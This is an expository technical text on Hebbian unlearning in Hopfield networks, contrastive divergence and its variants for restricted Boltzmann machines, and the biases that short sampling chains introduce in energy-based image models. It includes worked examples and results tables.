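Setting each neuron to its majority value across three unrelated stored patterns produces a mixture that matches each pattern at three quarters of the neurons, so its overlap with each is ½. The input to each neuron is then half the sum of its values in the three patterns. The sign of that sum is the majority value, so the mixture is stable. Its energy is $-3N/8$, compared with $-N/2$ for a stored pattern, so its energy minimum is three quarters as deep.

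Hopfield and colleagues illustrate this with 16 neurons, of which the first eight represent a name and the last eight a colour. The stored memories are "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". Walter appears in two of the three, so it dominates the name. The codes for white and black are exact opposites and cancel, so the colour is determined by grey. As a result, the network acquires a false memory of "Walter, grey".

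Fachechi and colleagues explain that when the number of stored patterns grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the number of mixtures grows roughly exponentially with the number of neurons. A network that starts in a random state is therefore much more likely to end in a mixture as the load rises. Overloaded networks also have many stable states that resemble no stored pattern.

### The unlearning rule

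The 1983 procedure starts the network in a random state, lets it settle in some state $s^*$, and subtracts a small multiple of that state from the weights:

$$J_{ij} \leftarrow J_{ij} - \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\, s_i^* s_j^*, \qquad i \neq j.$$

This is Hebb's rule with the sign reversed and a small factor $\varepsilon$ in front. (Hopfield and colleagues left out the $1/N$ in both rules, which makes no difference to the dynamics.) Putting the change into the energy formula shows what one step does to an arbitrary state $s$. If $q$ is the overlap between $s$ and $s^*$, the energy of $s$ changes by

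$$\Delta E(s) = \frac{\varepsilon N}{2}\, q^2 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

In a large network the second term is negligible. Unlearning raises the energy of the state that the network reached by $\varepsilon N/2$, and raises the energy of other states in proportion to the square of their overlap $q$ with it. Each pattern in a three-way mixture has $q = ½$, so unlearning this false memory also raises the energy of the three true memories, but only by a quarter as much.

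The derivative of the energy with respect to $J_{ij}$ is $-s_i s_j$, so Hebb's rule is a single positive-phase step on all the patterns, and each unlearning step is a negative-phase step on one sample. Ventura shows that unlearning is equivalent to a two-step version of training a Boltzmann machine, a network with the same kind of energy but noisy neurons. Ventura also mentions that Geoffrey Hinton had noticed the resemblance. The samples differ from a Boltzmann machine's because, in unlearning, the chance of drawing a state is the share of random starts that lead to it, which depends on the width of its valley and only indirectly on its energy.

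The samples aren't labeled as true memories or mixtures, so the unlearning rule subtracts both in the same way. Hopfield and colleagues partly wanted this. Some stored memories attract far more random starts than others, an imbalance they nicknamed the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem, and unlearning most often weakens the states that attract the most starts.

They tested the rule on 32 neurons with five stored memories and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At first the most accessible memory attracted three times as many random starts as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced that ratio to 1.4 and lowered the share of starts that ended in false memories. Two other simple changes, clipping the weights and adding a threshold, did not help as much. The researchers' explanation was that neither change uses information about which states the network reaches.

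The idea became famous because Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed, in the same issue of *Nature*, that the brain does something similar in REM sleep and that dreams are the false memories being unlearned. Kinouchi and Kinouchi, in *Dreams, Endocannabinoids and Itinerant Dynamics in Neural Networks*, recount how badly dream researchers and psychotherapists took this. Physicists still call unlearning "dreaming".

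### How much it helps, and when to stop

A test with five memories provides little evidence about capacity. In *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning*, Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022) ran the procedure on networks of up to 800 neurons and tracked the least stable neuron across all stored patterns. If that neuron receives input of the right sign, every pattern is a resting state without errors. They found that unlearning can make all patterns stable in this way up to a load of 0.589, more than four times the limit of Hebb's rule.

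It works only within a window, however. The worst neuron's stability rises above zero after $D_{\text{in}}$ steps, peaks at $D_{\text{top}}$ and falls below zero again after $D_{\text{fin}}$. For random patterns at load $\alpha$, the fitted formulas are

$$D_{\text{top}} = \frac N\varepsilon (1.02\,\alpha - 0.05),$$

$$D_{\text{in}} = D_{\text{top}} - \frac N\varepsilon \sqrt{0.023 - 0.039\,\alpha}, \qquad D_{\text{fin}} = D_{\text{top}} + \frac N\varepsilon \sqrt{0.013 - 0.022\,\alpha}.$$

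The table applies them to a network of 800 neurons with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each step removes 1 per cent of what storing one pattern adds, so the total subtracted equals the total added by Hebb's rule after $P/\varepsilon$ steps. The last column gives this number.

| Load | Patterns | All stable from step | Most stable at step | All stable until step | $P/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
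| 0.3 | 240 | 12,000 | 20,500 | 26,900 | 24,000 |
| 0.4 | 320 | 21,800 | 28,600 | 33,800 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 32,100 | 36,800 | 40,400 | 40,000 |

The window narrows as the load grows and closes at a load of 0.589. Benedetti and colleagues found that recall from damaged copies is best at $D_{\text{in}}$, when the last pattern has only just become stable, rather than at the peak, where the patterns have the largest safety margin. At $D_{\text{in}}$ the network did as well as one trained by a supervised method that checks every pattern at every step. That is impressive for a procedure that never uses the patterns after storing them, but knowing when to stop still requires checking the patterns or knowing the load.

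Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, tracked recall throughout unlearning in networks of 200 neurons. Below the Hebbian limit, the network can recall all its patterns before unlearning begins. It still recalls them all at first, but eventually loses every one. Above the limit, recall starts at zero, rises and returns to zero. If the load is too high, it never rises much. They put the highest workable load at around 0.8, above the earlier figure of 0.59, because they count a pattern as recalled even if up to 2 per cent of its neurons are wrong. When they require perfect recall, their simulations agree with the earlier figure.

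### Why the true memories disappear

Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning would destroy the stored memories. Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, give the clearest account of how unlearning changes the network. They describe the weights by their eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of network states, and their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the weights reinforce activity in each direction. Random patterns resemble each other a little by chance, so Hebb's rule makes some directions much stronger than others. Unlearning mainly reduces the largest eigenvalues and hardly changes most of the eigenvectors. After enough steps, the strong directions are all about equally strong, and the patterns interfere with each other much less.

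Once the large eigenvalues are level, further steps shrink them together. The researchers showed this for a simplified procedure that subtracts the strongest of the original eigenvectors at each step, instead of a sampled state, and reaches almost the same capacity. With this procedure, all the weights reach zero after $P/\varepsilon$ steps for loads below 0.5. In the table, the original procedure also starts to lose memories at around that point.

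Kinouchi and Kinouchi call unlearning self-limiting, because a state that has lost depth attracts fewer random starts and so is unlearned less often. This is true of any single state, but the procedure as a whole does not limit itself, since the network always settles somewhere and every step subtracts the same amount. In the full two-term gradient, the data term would add an equal amount back. In the 1983 procedure, the patterns are stored only once, before unlearning starts, so nothing later restores a memory that the subtractions have weakened. Gradient ascent on a text likewise has no term to restore what it weakens in a language model.

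### Reinforcing the stored patterns

The obvious remedy is to keep storing the patterns during unlearning. Fachechi and colleagues removed mixtures while reinforcing the stored patterns, and showed that the weights converge, with high probability, to a projection onto those patterns. These weights leave any linear combination of the stored patterns unchanged and cancel any component orthogonal to them. The capacity rises to one pattern per neuron, the theoretical maximum for random patterns in a network with symmetric weights.

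Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, reached the same capacity with a rule hardly more complicated than the original. At each step they pick one stored pattern $\xi^\mu$ at random, let the network settle from a random start, and apply both changes together:

$$J_{ij} \leftarrow J_{ij} + \frac{1}{\tau N}\big(\xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu - s_i^* s_j^*\big),$$

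where $\tau$ sets the speed. As in maximum likelihood, to which Serricchio and colleagues compare their rule, the two terms balance, here once pairs of neurons agree as often in the sampled states as in the patterns. The main difference is that their samples are always the bottoms of valleys, without the random noise of a true sample from the model.

With 1,000 neurons and a load of 0.4, all the patterns became stable, and the network could recover them from copies with about 15 per cent of the neurons wrong. Continuing the procedure did no damage, so it didn't have to be stopped at a particular point. But the capacity figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the valleys narrow as the load rises. At a load of 1, the network recalls a random pattern only if it starts from a perfect copy.

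Some states that nobody stored are useful, which complicates the idea of a false memory. Serricchio and colleagues also trained a network on far more small images of handwritten digits than it could store. With 10,240 images or more, the individual images were no longer stable, and the network responded to them just as it did to images it had not been trained on. The new resting states lay closer to the average shape of each digit. These states are useful for recognising digits, but a rule that removed everything except the training images would have removed them too.

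The amount of storing has to closely match the amount of unlearning. Marinari and colleagues varied the number of storing and unlearning steps in each cycle, with equal step sizes and a load of 0.8. Recall was good only when the two numbers were about equal. It fell to zero when there was more unlearning than storing, and false memories remained when there was too little unlearning. Serricchio and colleagues describe their method as almost free of parameters to tune, which is fair only because it fixes the ratio at one to one.

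Limiting the size of the weights makes the balance between learning and unlearning far less delicate. When Marinari and colleagues kept every weight between −0.4 and 0.4, a wide range of ratios of unlearning to learning worked, and the best results came from subtracting less than was added. Too much unlearning still destroyed all the memories. A network with limited weights also keeps only its most recent patterns. Extrapolating to large networks at a load of 0.4, they estimate that such a network can recall about 43 patterns per 1,000 neurons without unlearning and 139 with it. This threefold gain only brings the network back to roughly what Hebb's rule achieves with unlimited weights.

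Another way to protect the memories is to choose samples that contain less of them. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, studied a variant from the 1990s that subtracts the average correlations of a very noisy network instead of individual resting states. The noise is too strong for the network to settle into a stored pattern, so the correlations should reflect the false memories more than the true ones. In the approximation they analyse, a single subtraction replaces the thousands of small steps:

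$$J' = J - \varepsilon\,(I - \gamma J)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and a smaller $\gamma$ means more noise. This again weakens the strongest directions most. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, an eigenvalue of 1 falls by 0.83 and an eigenvalue of 2 by 2.5.

At those settings they estimate a capacity of 0.272, about twice that of Hebb's rule. The best settings give about 0.4, but they lie in a narrow crescent. For small $\gamma$, the strength has to be close to $1/\gamma - 2 - \alpha$. These calculations are approximate, and the supporting simulations start from a stored pattern, so they test whether true memories survive but not how often a random start still ends in a false one. Unlearning may also weaken the true memories. In an ordinary Hopfield network, some patterns remain retrievable under noise even though they are no longer the deepest valleys. After unlearning,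 this fragile recall disappears above a certain noise level, perhaps because the subtraction has made those valleys shallower as well.

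## Contrastive divergence in restricted Boltzmann machines

Unlearning in a Hopfield network starts from random states, so it can find false memories anywhere in the network. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, is the standard way to train a related model, the restricted Boltzmann machine. It starts its sampling chains at the data instead and is fast because it runs them for only a few steps. But those steps may never reach a spurious mode far from the data, and then training doesn't raise that mode's energy.

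### The machine and the algorithm

A restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, has two layers of units, each of which is either 0 or 1. The visible units $v_i$ hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units $h_j$ respond to patterns among them. Weights connect units in different layers but never two units in the same layer, which is the restriction in the name. The energy is

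$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j - \sum_i b_i v_i - \sum_j c_j h_j,$$

where the biases $b_i$ and $c_j$ make individual units more or less likely to be on. For fixed visible units, the hidden units are independent of each other, so a sampler can redraw the whole layer at once from $p(h_j = 1 \mid v) = \sigma(c_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij})$. The same is true in the other direction. One step of Gibbs sampling redraws the hidden layer and then the visible layer.

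For a weight $w_{ij}$, both phases of the likelihood gradient are averages of $v_i h_j$, and only the negative phase is hard to compute. CD-$k$ works in five steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples $v^{(0)}$ and compute the probability that each hidden unit is on.
2. Record the average of $v_i\, p(h_j = 1 \mid v^{(0)})$ over the batch. This is the positive phase.
3. Run $k$ steps of Gibbs sampling from each example, which gives the negative samples $v^{(k)}$.
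4. Record the same average for the negative samples.
5. Change $w_{ij}$ by the learning rate times the first average minus the second, discard the chains and start again from a new batch.

The most common choice is $k = 1$. Starting the chains at the data makes sense if the model is already good, because the data then look like its samples. If it is not, the chains drift away from the data towards states to which the model assigns too much probability, and the update raises the energy of those states.

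The bias has a simple exact form. Let $F(v) = -\log \sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}$ be the energy of a visible state after summing over the hidden units. For every state, $\nabla \log p(v) = -\nabla F(v) - \nabla \log Z$. Subtracting this equation for $v^{(k)}$ from the one for $v^{(0)}$ removes the partition function:

$$\nabla \log p(v^{(0)}) = \underbrace{-\nabla F(v^{(0)}) + \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(v^{(k)})]}_{\text{CD-}k\text{ update}} + \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p(v^{(k)})].$$

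CD-$k$ leaves out the last term. It would average to zero if $v^{(k)}$ followed the model's distribution, but it can be large if the chains are still near the data and the model has much of its probability elsewhere.

### Six states in a row

Suppose a model has six states in a row with energies 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 and −1, and the data consist of the first two states in equal numbers. As in the three-output example, the energies are the parameters. The partition function is 4.73, so the model gives the last state $e/4.73$, or 57.5 per cent, of the probability, even though the nearest data point is four states away.

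The sampler is a Metropolis chain that proposes each neighbour with probability one half and stays put if the proposal is past the end of the row. From the second state it moves to the third with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-6}$, about 0.0012. Half the chains start at the second state, so after one step about 6 in 10,000 are at the third state and the rest are still at states in the data.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
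|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Share of the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model probability | 0.2116 | 0.2116 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.5752 |
| Change in energy with exact sampling | −0.2884 | −0.2884 | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | +0.5752 |
| Change in energy with CD-1 | 0 | −0.0006 | +0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With exact sampling, one step of size 1 cuts the probability of the last state from 57.5 to 36 per cent. CD-1 leaves it at 57.5 per cent. It only lowers the second state and raises the third by a tiny amount, which makes the barrier slightly higher.

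CD-2 and CD-3 cannot reach the last state either, because it is four moves from the nearest data point. With CD-4, about one negative sample in 13,000 reaches it. A chain started at the data needs about 6,500 steps on average to reach it.

This problem arises only because the state with energy −1 is so far along the row. If it were third, with the three high-energy states after it, the model would still give it 57.5 per cent of the probability, but a quarter of the CD-1 samples would land on it and training would correct it quickly.

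The distant mode is hard to notice because the negative samples match the data almost perfectly, so training seems to have finished. *Selection of sequence motifs and generative Hopfield-Potts models for protein families* (2019) reports a case in models of related proteins. After enough training, the correlations between positions in the CD samples agreed with those in the natural sequences, but the correlations in independent samples from the same model did not.

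### How large the bias is in small machines

In machines with only a few units, researchers can compute the partition function exactly and compare CD with exact maximum likelihood. In *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005) also computed the exact distribution of the chain after one step, which removed sampling noise from the comparison. Their simplest machine had two visible units joined by a single weight. They showed that CD-1 and maximum likelihood settle on the same weight only when the data distribution lies on one of three particular planes in the space of possible distributions, so the two methods give different weights for almost every dataset.

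But the difference was usually small. Over 10,000 randomly chosen data distributions, it was almost always less than 5 per cent of the error that maximum likelihood left because the machine was too simple to fit the data. Larger differences occurred mainly when some states had almost no probability in the data. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton point out that real data are often like this, since most arrangements of pixels never occur as images. The six-state example is also like this, since four of its six states are empty.

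They then trained an RBM with six visible and four hidden units from 60 different starting points. Maximum likelihood converged to 27 solutions and CD-1 to 28, most of them in close pairs. The starting weights affected the final error much more than the method did. In a third test, on 3-by-3-pixel patches of handwritten digits, they ran CD-1 first and then a short period of exact training. This reached about the same error as exact training alone with roughly a tenth of the computation, if one exact update requires as much as 20 CD updates.

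These results are good evidence that CD ends up near a maximum-likelihood solution in small machines. They provide less evidence about distant modes, because nine binary pixels have only 512 states and a single Gibbs step can change all nine pixels.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, Fischer and Igel (2010) found that the likelihood could fall steadily during training on artificial datasets, especially when the data were hard for the RBM to learn. Reconstruction error, which measures how poorly the machine reconstructs a training example, was commonly used to decide when to stop training, but it did not reveal the decline. Carefully tuned weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, could prevent this decline.

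Both findings fit the formula for the bias. When the weights are small, the chains mix quickly and the missing term is small. As training increases the weights, many units become nearly certain to be on or off, so the chains mix more slowly and the missing term can grow.

Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the CD-1 update for RBMs is not the gradient of any function. Hinton had motivated the method as a way to reduce the difference

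$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of the chains after $k$ steps. But $p_k$ also changes with the weights, and the CD update ignores this. The proof has a practical consequence. Sufficiently small steps along a true gradient always improve some score, so they can never lead back to where they began. CD has no such score. Sutskever and Tieleman constructed an extra penalty on the weights that makes CD go round in a cycle forever. They call the penalty counterintuitive, so nobody should expect ordinary training runs to do this, but no quantity exists that a developer could watch and rely on to improve.

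### Why it often works anyway

Despite the proof, CD became the standard way to train RBMs, and the review *Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2018) calls it enormously valuable in practice. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020), which calls distant low-energy regions "unnoticed empty modes", also reports that CD seems to perform very well.

Part of the explanation is that a one-step chain takes little computation and stays close to its starting point, so its estimates vary little from batch to batch. The method can therefore make many fairly accurate updates in the time a long chain needs for one. Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) also gave it some theoretical support in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms*, proving that for certain models CD's error can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of data points grows. This is the usual rate for a good statistical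 method, and the remaining variance can be close to the theoretical minimum.

Their result holds for exponential families, models whose log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from the partition function, under certain regularity conditions. An RBM is not in this class once its hidden units are summed out. The result is also about how well CD recovers the true parameters of the distribution that produced the data. In the six-state example, no finite energies can give the four empty states zero probability, so there are no true parameters to recover.

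The most important reason is probably that most people wanted an RBM's hidden units as features for a classifier. Such a classifier only receives inputs resembling the data, so a mode far from the data does no harm. In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman (2008) trained RBMs to recognise spam, and the differences between CD-1, CD-10 and a less biased method were too small to measure reliably with 1,000 test emails.

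Developers who want to suppress a chatbot's bad outputs cannot count on this protection, because users type prompts the developers never tried. A language model samples exactly for any given prompt, so the closest counterpart to starting at the data is training on a fixed set of prompts. If a bad response occurs only with other prompts, sampling from the fixed set will hardly ever produce it.

### What happens when chains start elsewhere

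The weakness shows when an RBM generates data from scratch. Tieleman drew samples from two RBMs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The samples from the one trained with CD-1 did not look like digits, apart from a few that vaguely resembled a three.

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, ran a harder test on the same digits, starting chains from random pixels and running them for up to 100,000 steps. A machine trained with CD-10 never produced a digit, although its estimated likelihood was high. They report the same problem even with about 100 steps per training update. They also found that the chains take longer to mix as training proceeds, so a value of $k$ that is adequate at the start can become too small later.

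Decelle and colleagues repeat the usual explanation that CD lowers the energy around each data point and leaves high barriers between the resulting wells. Those barriers alone could keep a random chain away from the digits, even if the digits had most of the probability, so the experiment does not prove that distant spurious modes dominate the model. The high likelihood does not rule them out either, because Decelle and colleagues estimated the partition function by sampling, and a sampler that misses a large mode underestimates the partition function and so overestimates the likelihood.

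Starting the training chains at random avoids the dependence on the data, but ten steps are far too few for the chains to mix. The energies then adapt to the chain length, as they do in image models.

### Keeping the chains running

Tieleman's remedy was persistent contrastive divergence (PCD), which continues the chains from one update to the next instead of restarting them at the data. Each chain takes one Gibbs step per update, so PCD needs about as much computation as CD-1. This works because the model changes only slightly in one update, so a chain that was close to the old distribution should be close to the new one.

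In the six-state example, the first of 100 persistent chains that start at the data reaches the last state after about 65 updates, on average. With a step size of 1, each update then raises that state's energy by 0.01 for every chain in it. CD-1 restarts its chains at the data after each update, so they never reach the last state, however long training continues.

Tieleman found that PCD beat CD-1 and CD-10 on MNIST with 25 hidden units, few enough to compute the exact likelihood in about two hours. PCD was not the best method for modelling the outlines of horses. The machine for that task had 20 times as many weights as the one in his test on artificial shapes but the same training time, and he suspected that PCD needed longer.

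Every method tested on the artificial shapes also did best with some weight decay, even though the supply of examples was unlimited and weight decay is normally used to prevent overfitting to a limited dataset. CD-1 needed about twelve times as much as PCD. Tieleman's explanation is that small weights make the chains mix faster, which matters most for the methods that sample least thoroughly. The drawback is that small weights also limit how sharply the model can distinguish good states from bad ones.

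PCD works with larger learning rates than the argument about slow change would allow. *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (Tieleman and Hinton, 2009) explains this by the interaction between learning and sampling. If many chains get stuck in one mode, so that its share of the chains exceeds its share of the data, each update raises the energy of that mode until some of the chains get out. By then its energy is too high for them to return soon. Training therefore moves the chains to new regions much faster than they would move if the energies stayed fixed.

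Accurate final weights need a small learning rate, but moving the chains needs a large one. Tieleman and Hinton therefore added a second set of "fast" weights, which affect only the chains. The fast weights learn at a high rate and lose 5 per cent of their value after each update, so they push a chain out of its current mode without permanently changing the model. On MNIST, this method reached the same performance as PCD in about a quarter of the time. With a small model and plenty of time, it did slightly worse than PCD.

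Neither version guarantees that the chains visit every mode. Fischer and Igel saw the likelihood fall with both versions and with ordinary CD. The pressure that drives a chain out of a mode also does not steer it towards the bad region that matters most.

Persistent chains also cause problems when the model takes an input. Mnih, Larochelle and Hinton (2012) explain in *Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Structured Output Prediction* that PCD does not apply to RBMs that predict one set of variables from another. Each input defines its own distribution over outputs, so a chain that has converged for one input is of little use for the next.

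### Flattening the barriers

Tempering tackles the barriers directly. In parallel tempering, several chains run side by side, each with all its energies divided by a different temperature $T$. At $T = 6$, the chain in the six-state example moves from the second state to the third with probability 0.18 instead of 0.0012. From time to time the sampler proposes to exchange the states of a cold chain and a hotter one, and accepts with probability

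$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{T_{\text{cold}}} - \tfrac{1}{T_{\text{hot}}}\Big)(E_{\text{cold}} - E_{\text{hot}})\Big]\Big\}.$$

If the hot chain has reached the last state, with energy −1, and the cold chain is still on the data at energy 0, the exchange is always accepted. The chain at $T = 1$ then provides a negative sample from the spurious mode without having crossed the barrier.

Desjardins, Courville and colleagues (2010), in *Tempered Markov Chain Monte Carlo for training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, proposed tempering after finding that ordinary Gibbs sampling often misses much of the variety in a trained RBM. They suspected that this also makes PCD worse at finding spurious modes. The main drawback of tempering is the computation needed to run the extra chains. Exchanges succeed only between chains with fairly similar temperatures, so a large model needs many chains.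 *Adaptive Parallel Tempering for Stochastic Maximum Likelihood Learning of RBMs* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2010) describes a trade-off between computation and mixing.

*Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) replaces the hot chains with copies of the model saved earlier in training, and finds that this samples better than optimised parallel tempering. For data in separate clusters, it also recommends starting from a simplified machine to avoid an early stage of training when sampling almost stops. *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) still treats slow mixing as an open problem and notes that most tempering methods only allow moves between neighbouring temperatures.

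### Searching for the lowest energy

*Mode-Assisted Unsupervised Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Manukian, Pei and colleagues, 2020) uses an optimisation program instead of random moves to reach distant modes. In some updates, the program searches for the lowest-energy state, which is then used as the only negative sample. These updates are rare at first and increase to between 5 and 10 per cent of the total. The rest use CD or PCD.

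In the six-state example, the search returns the last state immediately. One update of size 1 raises its energy from −1 to 0 and lowers the energy of each data state by 0.5, which reduces the spurious mode's probability from 57.5 to 23 per cent. The two data states now have the lowest energy, so the next search returns one of them and the update raises its energy, although it is not a spurious mode. Manukian and colleagues describe the result as a seesaw. Lowering one state's probability can make another state the new mode, but the new mode is usually less probable than the old one, and the swings shrink until all the data states are equally likely.

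They compared log-likelihoods on small machines, and values closer to zero are better. The figures are totals over all training patterns for the two artificial datasets and averages per image for the digits.

| Method | Shifting bar | Bars and stripes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | −20.42 | −61.08 | −152.42 |
| PCD-1 | −21.71 | −57.01 | −140.43 |
| Parallel tempering | −20.57 | −51.99 | −142.00 |
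| Mode-assisted training | −19.85 | −50.79 | −136.42 |
| Best possible | −19.77 | −41.59 | unknown |

Mode-assisted training ranks first every time, while the order of the others varies. CD-1 beats PCD and tempering on the shifting bar, a set of nine patterns that each have a single unit switched on. But its score there means that the machine gives those nine patterns at least 93 per cent of the probability, which leaves little for spurious modes. The figures also come from the best of 25 runs, so they leave out the failures. In a separate test on a slightly larger machine, mode-assisted training never diverged, but CD often did, even when it was allowed chains of 720 steps to offset the computation used by mode-assisted training's search.

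The gap on bars and stripes arose instead because the machine had only four hidden units, too few to represent the data well. With nine hidden units, mode-assisted training reached −41.82.

The method has limits that matter for larger models. Finding the lowest-energy state of an RBM is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Manukian and colleagues relied on a specialised solver for the digits. The pull towards equal probabilities is also wrong for data in which some patterns are more common than others, so they had to use fewer mode updates on bars and stripes. A wide region of mildly probable states can also hold a lot of probability without containing the lowest-energy state. Suppressing bad text requires samples from the whole region, and some researchers train a second model to find them.

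## Short chains in image models and what they leave behind

Image models have a different problem with short chains. Their training chains often start from random noise instead of the data, and they stop long before their samples follow the model's distribution. Training then corrects the energies as if those samples were typical of the model. This went unnoticed for years because the samples looked good. In 2019, Nijkamp and colleagues ran such chains for longer than training had, and the realistic images became oversaturated.

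### Letting the chain run on

The downhill move and the added noise in a Langevin step have to be in balance. The chain just moves downhill if the slopes are very steep compared with the noise, and it wanders at random if they are very shallow.

Nijkamp and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, in two ways. In the first, they ran 100-step chains from fresh noise at every update. After training, 100 steps from noise gave varied and realistic faces and flowers. But longer chains reached oversaturated images with much lower energy than any real photograph, even when they started from photographs of flowers. The model therefore gave most of its probability to images unlike anything in the data.

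Long chains revealed the same defect in all the earlier models of this kind that were examined. One came from *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), which uses an energy function both to define a probability distribution and to generate samples by running a fixed number of Langevin steps. The samples generated by that model did not follow the distribution its energy function defined.

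The other method used persistent chains, with 500 steps per update and carefully tuned noise. A step size $\varepsilon$ of about 0.015 worked for images of 32 by 32 pixels with values between −1 and 1. Long-run samples from these models stayed realistic. Starting the chains from noise at each update would have taken about 20,000 steps to get the same result. However, Nijkamp and colleagues accept a long chain as approximately converged even if it never moves between separate modes, so realistic long-run images do not show that each mode has the right share of the probability.

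### How a short chain distorts the energy

A one-dimensional example shows where the error comes from. Suppose the data are numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has the energy $E(y) = a y^2/2$. The model's distribution is then a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt a$, so the correct value of $a$ is 1. The training chains start from noise with a standard deviation of 10 and use $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

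The gradient for $a$ compares the average of $y^2$ in the samples with its average in the data, so training stops when the samples at the end of the chain have a standard deviation of 1.

| Steps per training chain | Learned $a$ | Standard deviation of samples after those steps | Standard deviation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
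| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the correct energy, 100 steps would only reduce the samples' standard deviation from 10 to about 6. Training compensates by making the energy nearly five times too steep. The samples then match the data at step 100, but if the chain continues, their standard deviation falls to 0.46. Even when the chain starts on the data, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47 within 100 steps.

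Weak noise makes this much worse. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, the chain needs about 100 times as many steps to get equally close to the model's distribution. When Nijkamp and colleagues ran two-dimensional tests with 100 steps from noise and too small an $\varepsilon$, the short-run samples reflected the true distribution, but the learned density was far too concentrated.

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved a general version. After $k$ steps from a starting distribution $p_0$, the chain's distribution is the model's distribution plus a correction $\Lambda_\theta$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. The estimated negative phase is therefore

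$$\mathbb{E}_{k}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] + \sum_y \Lambda_\theta(y;\, k, p_0)\, \nabla_\theta E_\theta(y).$$

The last term is the bias. If training converges, the average energy gradient over the data matches the average over the $k$-step samples, not the average over the model's own distribution. Reproducing the statistics of the data then requires sampling exactly as in training, with the same starting distribution and number of steps.

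### Why stable training proves little

Developers usually watch the difference between the average energy of the data and that of the negative samples,

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[E_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{chain}}[E_\theta].$$

The difference $d$ grows without limit if training diverges, so a value that stays near zero indicates that training has not diverged. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that it also matters whether the chains have converged to the model's distribution, which can't be determined from $d$.

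They attribute the stability to feedback between slopes and samples, which works whether or not the chains converge. When the data have lower energy than the samples ($d < 0$), the updates tend to make the slopes steeper. The next chains get further downhill in the same number of steps, until their samples have lower energy than the data. $d$ is then positive, and the updates make the slopes shallower again.

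When the noise added at each step is weak and the chains start from noise images, the feedback adjusts the energy's slopes so that the average movement per step, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the distance from a noise image to a real one. Doubling the number of steps then halves the average movement per step and brings the chains no closer to mixing.

The one-dimensional model with 100-step chains has $d = 0$ exactly. The data and the chain samples both have an average energy of 2.4, while true samples from the model would average 0.5, a mismatch that a plot of $d$ would not show.

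Chains that start at the data can fail in the opposite way. When the noise is weak, they move downhill from real images, so the samples nearly always have lower energy than the data. Repeated updates then flatten the energy until it is the same everywhere. Nijkamp and colleagues knew of no one who had trained this kind of image model with ordinary contrastive divergence, and they suggest this collapse as a possible reason.

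### Boltzmann machines that store the length of the chain

The effect does not depend on deep networks. Decelle and colleagues found it in RBMs in 2021, in the same experiments where CD-10 failed to produce digits. They trained three RBMs with ten Gibbs steps per update, changing only where the chains started, and then sampled from each one starting from random pixels.

| Start of the training chains | Samples from random pixels | Estimated likelihood of the data |
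|---|---|---|
| Training images (CD-10) | No digits, even after 100,000 steps | High |
| Previous samples (PCD-10) | Digits, but only after a very long run, with too many 0s | Very high |
| Random pixels | Digits after 10 steps, later too many 1s | Very poor |

The random-start machine made digits fastest but had the worst likelihood. It had learned to turn random pixels into digits in ten steps, but its own distribution matched the data poorly.

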